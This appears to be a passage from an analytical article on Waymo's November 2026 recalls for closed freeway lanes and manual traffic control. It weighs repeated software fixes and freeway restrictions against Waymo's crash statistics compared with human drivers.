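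Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the first (26E086) concerns closed freeway lanes and covers all 4,488 vehicles in the driverless fleet. As of 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways. California's restrictions will stay in place until the company demonstrates that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

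The second recall concerns intersections where an officer directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer from view, and that a collision followed. An instruction to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight, so the car's software needs to retain it. Waymo had completed an update for this fault by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

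### What the repeated fixes achieved

Waymo can update its whole fleet quickly. The June software reached thousands of cars in two weeks, faster than any authority could retrain as many human drivers. After each fix, the company can also add the situation to its tests. If US roads had only a few kinds of unusual conditions, this method would eventually deal with most of them.

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes a fleet that keeps meeting situations it isn't prepared for as it spreads to more cities. The construction zones are more worrying because they were no longer new by October. Waymo had changed its operations in April and its software in June to deal with closed lanes, and cars still entered them. A fix for ramp signs in Phoenix had not prepared the fleet for cones in the Bay Area a month later. Similarly, training on some kinds of disturbance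 gave software agents only part of the skill they needed for others.

These counts do not show whether the cars were getting better. The filings list 13 entries in April and May and 11 between 1 October and 9 November, but they do not say how many closures the cars passed correctly. If the cars met 1,100 closed lanes in the autumn, they failed at 1% of them, which would be alarming, but if they met 110,000, they failed at 0.01%, which might be better than human drivers manage.

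The entries also came in clusters, with 15 of the 24 on just three days (five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November). Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same roadworks, whereas if one human driver misreads a line of cones, the next may well read it correctly. Several cars can therefore enter the same work site before anybody intervenes. Waymo could reduce this risk by closing a stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as one car has trouble there.

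Keeping cars off freeways is the most dependable remedy so far, because Waymo only has to know where the freeways are, which is much easier than recognising every arrangement of signs and cones. Passengers lose a useful service, but the workers behind the cones no longer depend on an update that may be incomplete. After the May entries, Waymo restored freeway driving before it had evidence from ordinary use that its fix worked. A slower return, with a person at the wheel until the cars had passed many unfamiliar closures, would have produced that evidence at less risk to workers.

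### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo's crash record supports a much more favourable view. Sataua reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

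Such a comparison divides crashes by miles driven and compares the result with a human rate. The human rate has to come from similar roads, because the risks per mile in a dense city differ from those on a country road. Analysts also have to allow for minor human crashes that nobody reports to the police. The choice of benchmark can therefore change the percentages, but only a very large error could explain a difference of 82%.

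Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it difficult to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by older versions. The school-bus fault, for example, appeared with a single release.

The record also includes little driving in some of the conditions at issue. It ends in June, before the autumn's freeway entries. Waymo offered freeway trips to passengers in California only from November 2025 and restricted them in May, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on city streets. Even 270 million miles is a short distance for judging the rarest outcomes. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over that distance.

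An average over all these miles can hide very poor performance in a rare condition. Suppose a fleet has injury crashes at 16% of the human rate on 99.9% of its miles, and at 20 times the human rate on the remaining 0.1%. Its overall rate is

0.999 × 0.16 + 0.001 × 20 = 0.18,

which is still 82% below the human rate. There is no evidence that Waymo's cars are this dangerous in any condition, but the overall figure could not rule it out.

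Many of the incidents would not appear in crash statistics. The stalled cars of December and July blocked traffic, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 24 freeway entries. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a collision rate as high as one in eight entries. The entries were also clustered, which makes the evidence weaker. A risk that high would be unacceptable for workers on foot behind the cones, even if the fleet as a whole is safer than human drivers.

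The crash figures still matter despite this. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and drive into floods, and Waymo considered how often people pass buses illegally before it decided on its 2025 recall. If the comparison is roughly right, replacing a Waymo trip with a human-driven one would usually make an injury more likely. The incidents are a reason to restrict the cars in particular conditions, such as freeways with roadworks, and let them keep operating where their record is good. California did this when it barred them from freeways but not from city streets.

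Reimer thinks a growing fleet has to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to win public trust. This is a judgement about what people will accept, so crash statistics cannot settle it. Waymo could show whether its cars are getting better at handling unusual conditions by publishing, for each software version, how many closed lanes, stopped school buses and dark signals they met and how many they handled correctly. After the blackout, it reported more than 7,000 successful crossings but not the number of cars that got stuck.
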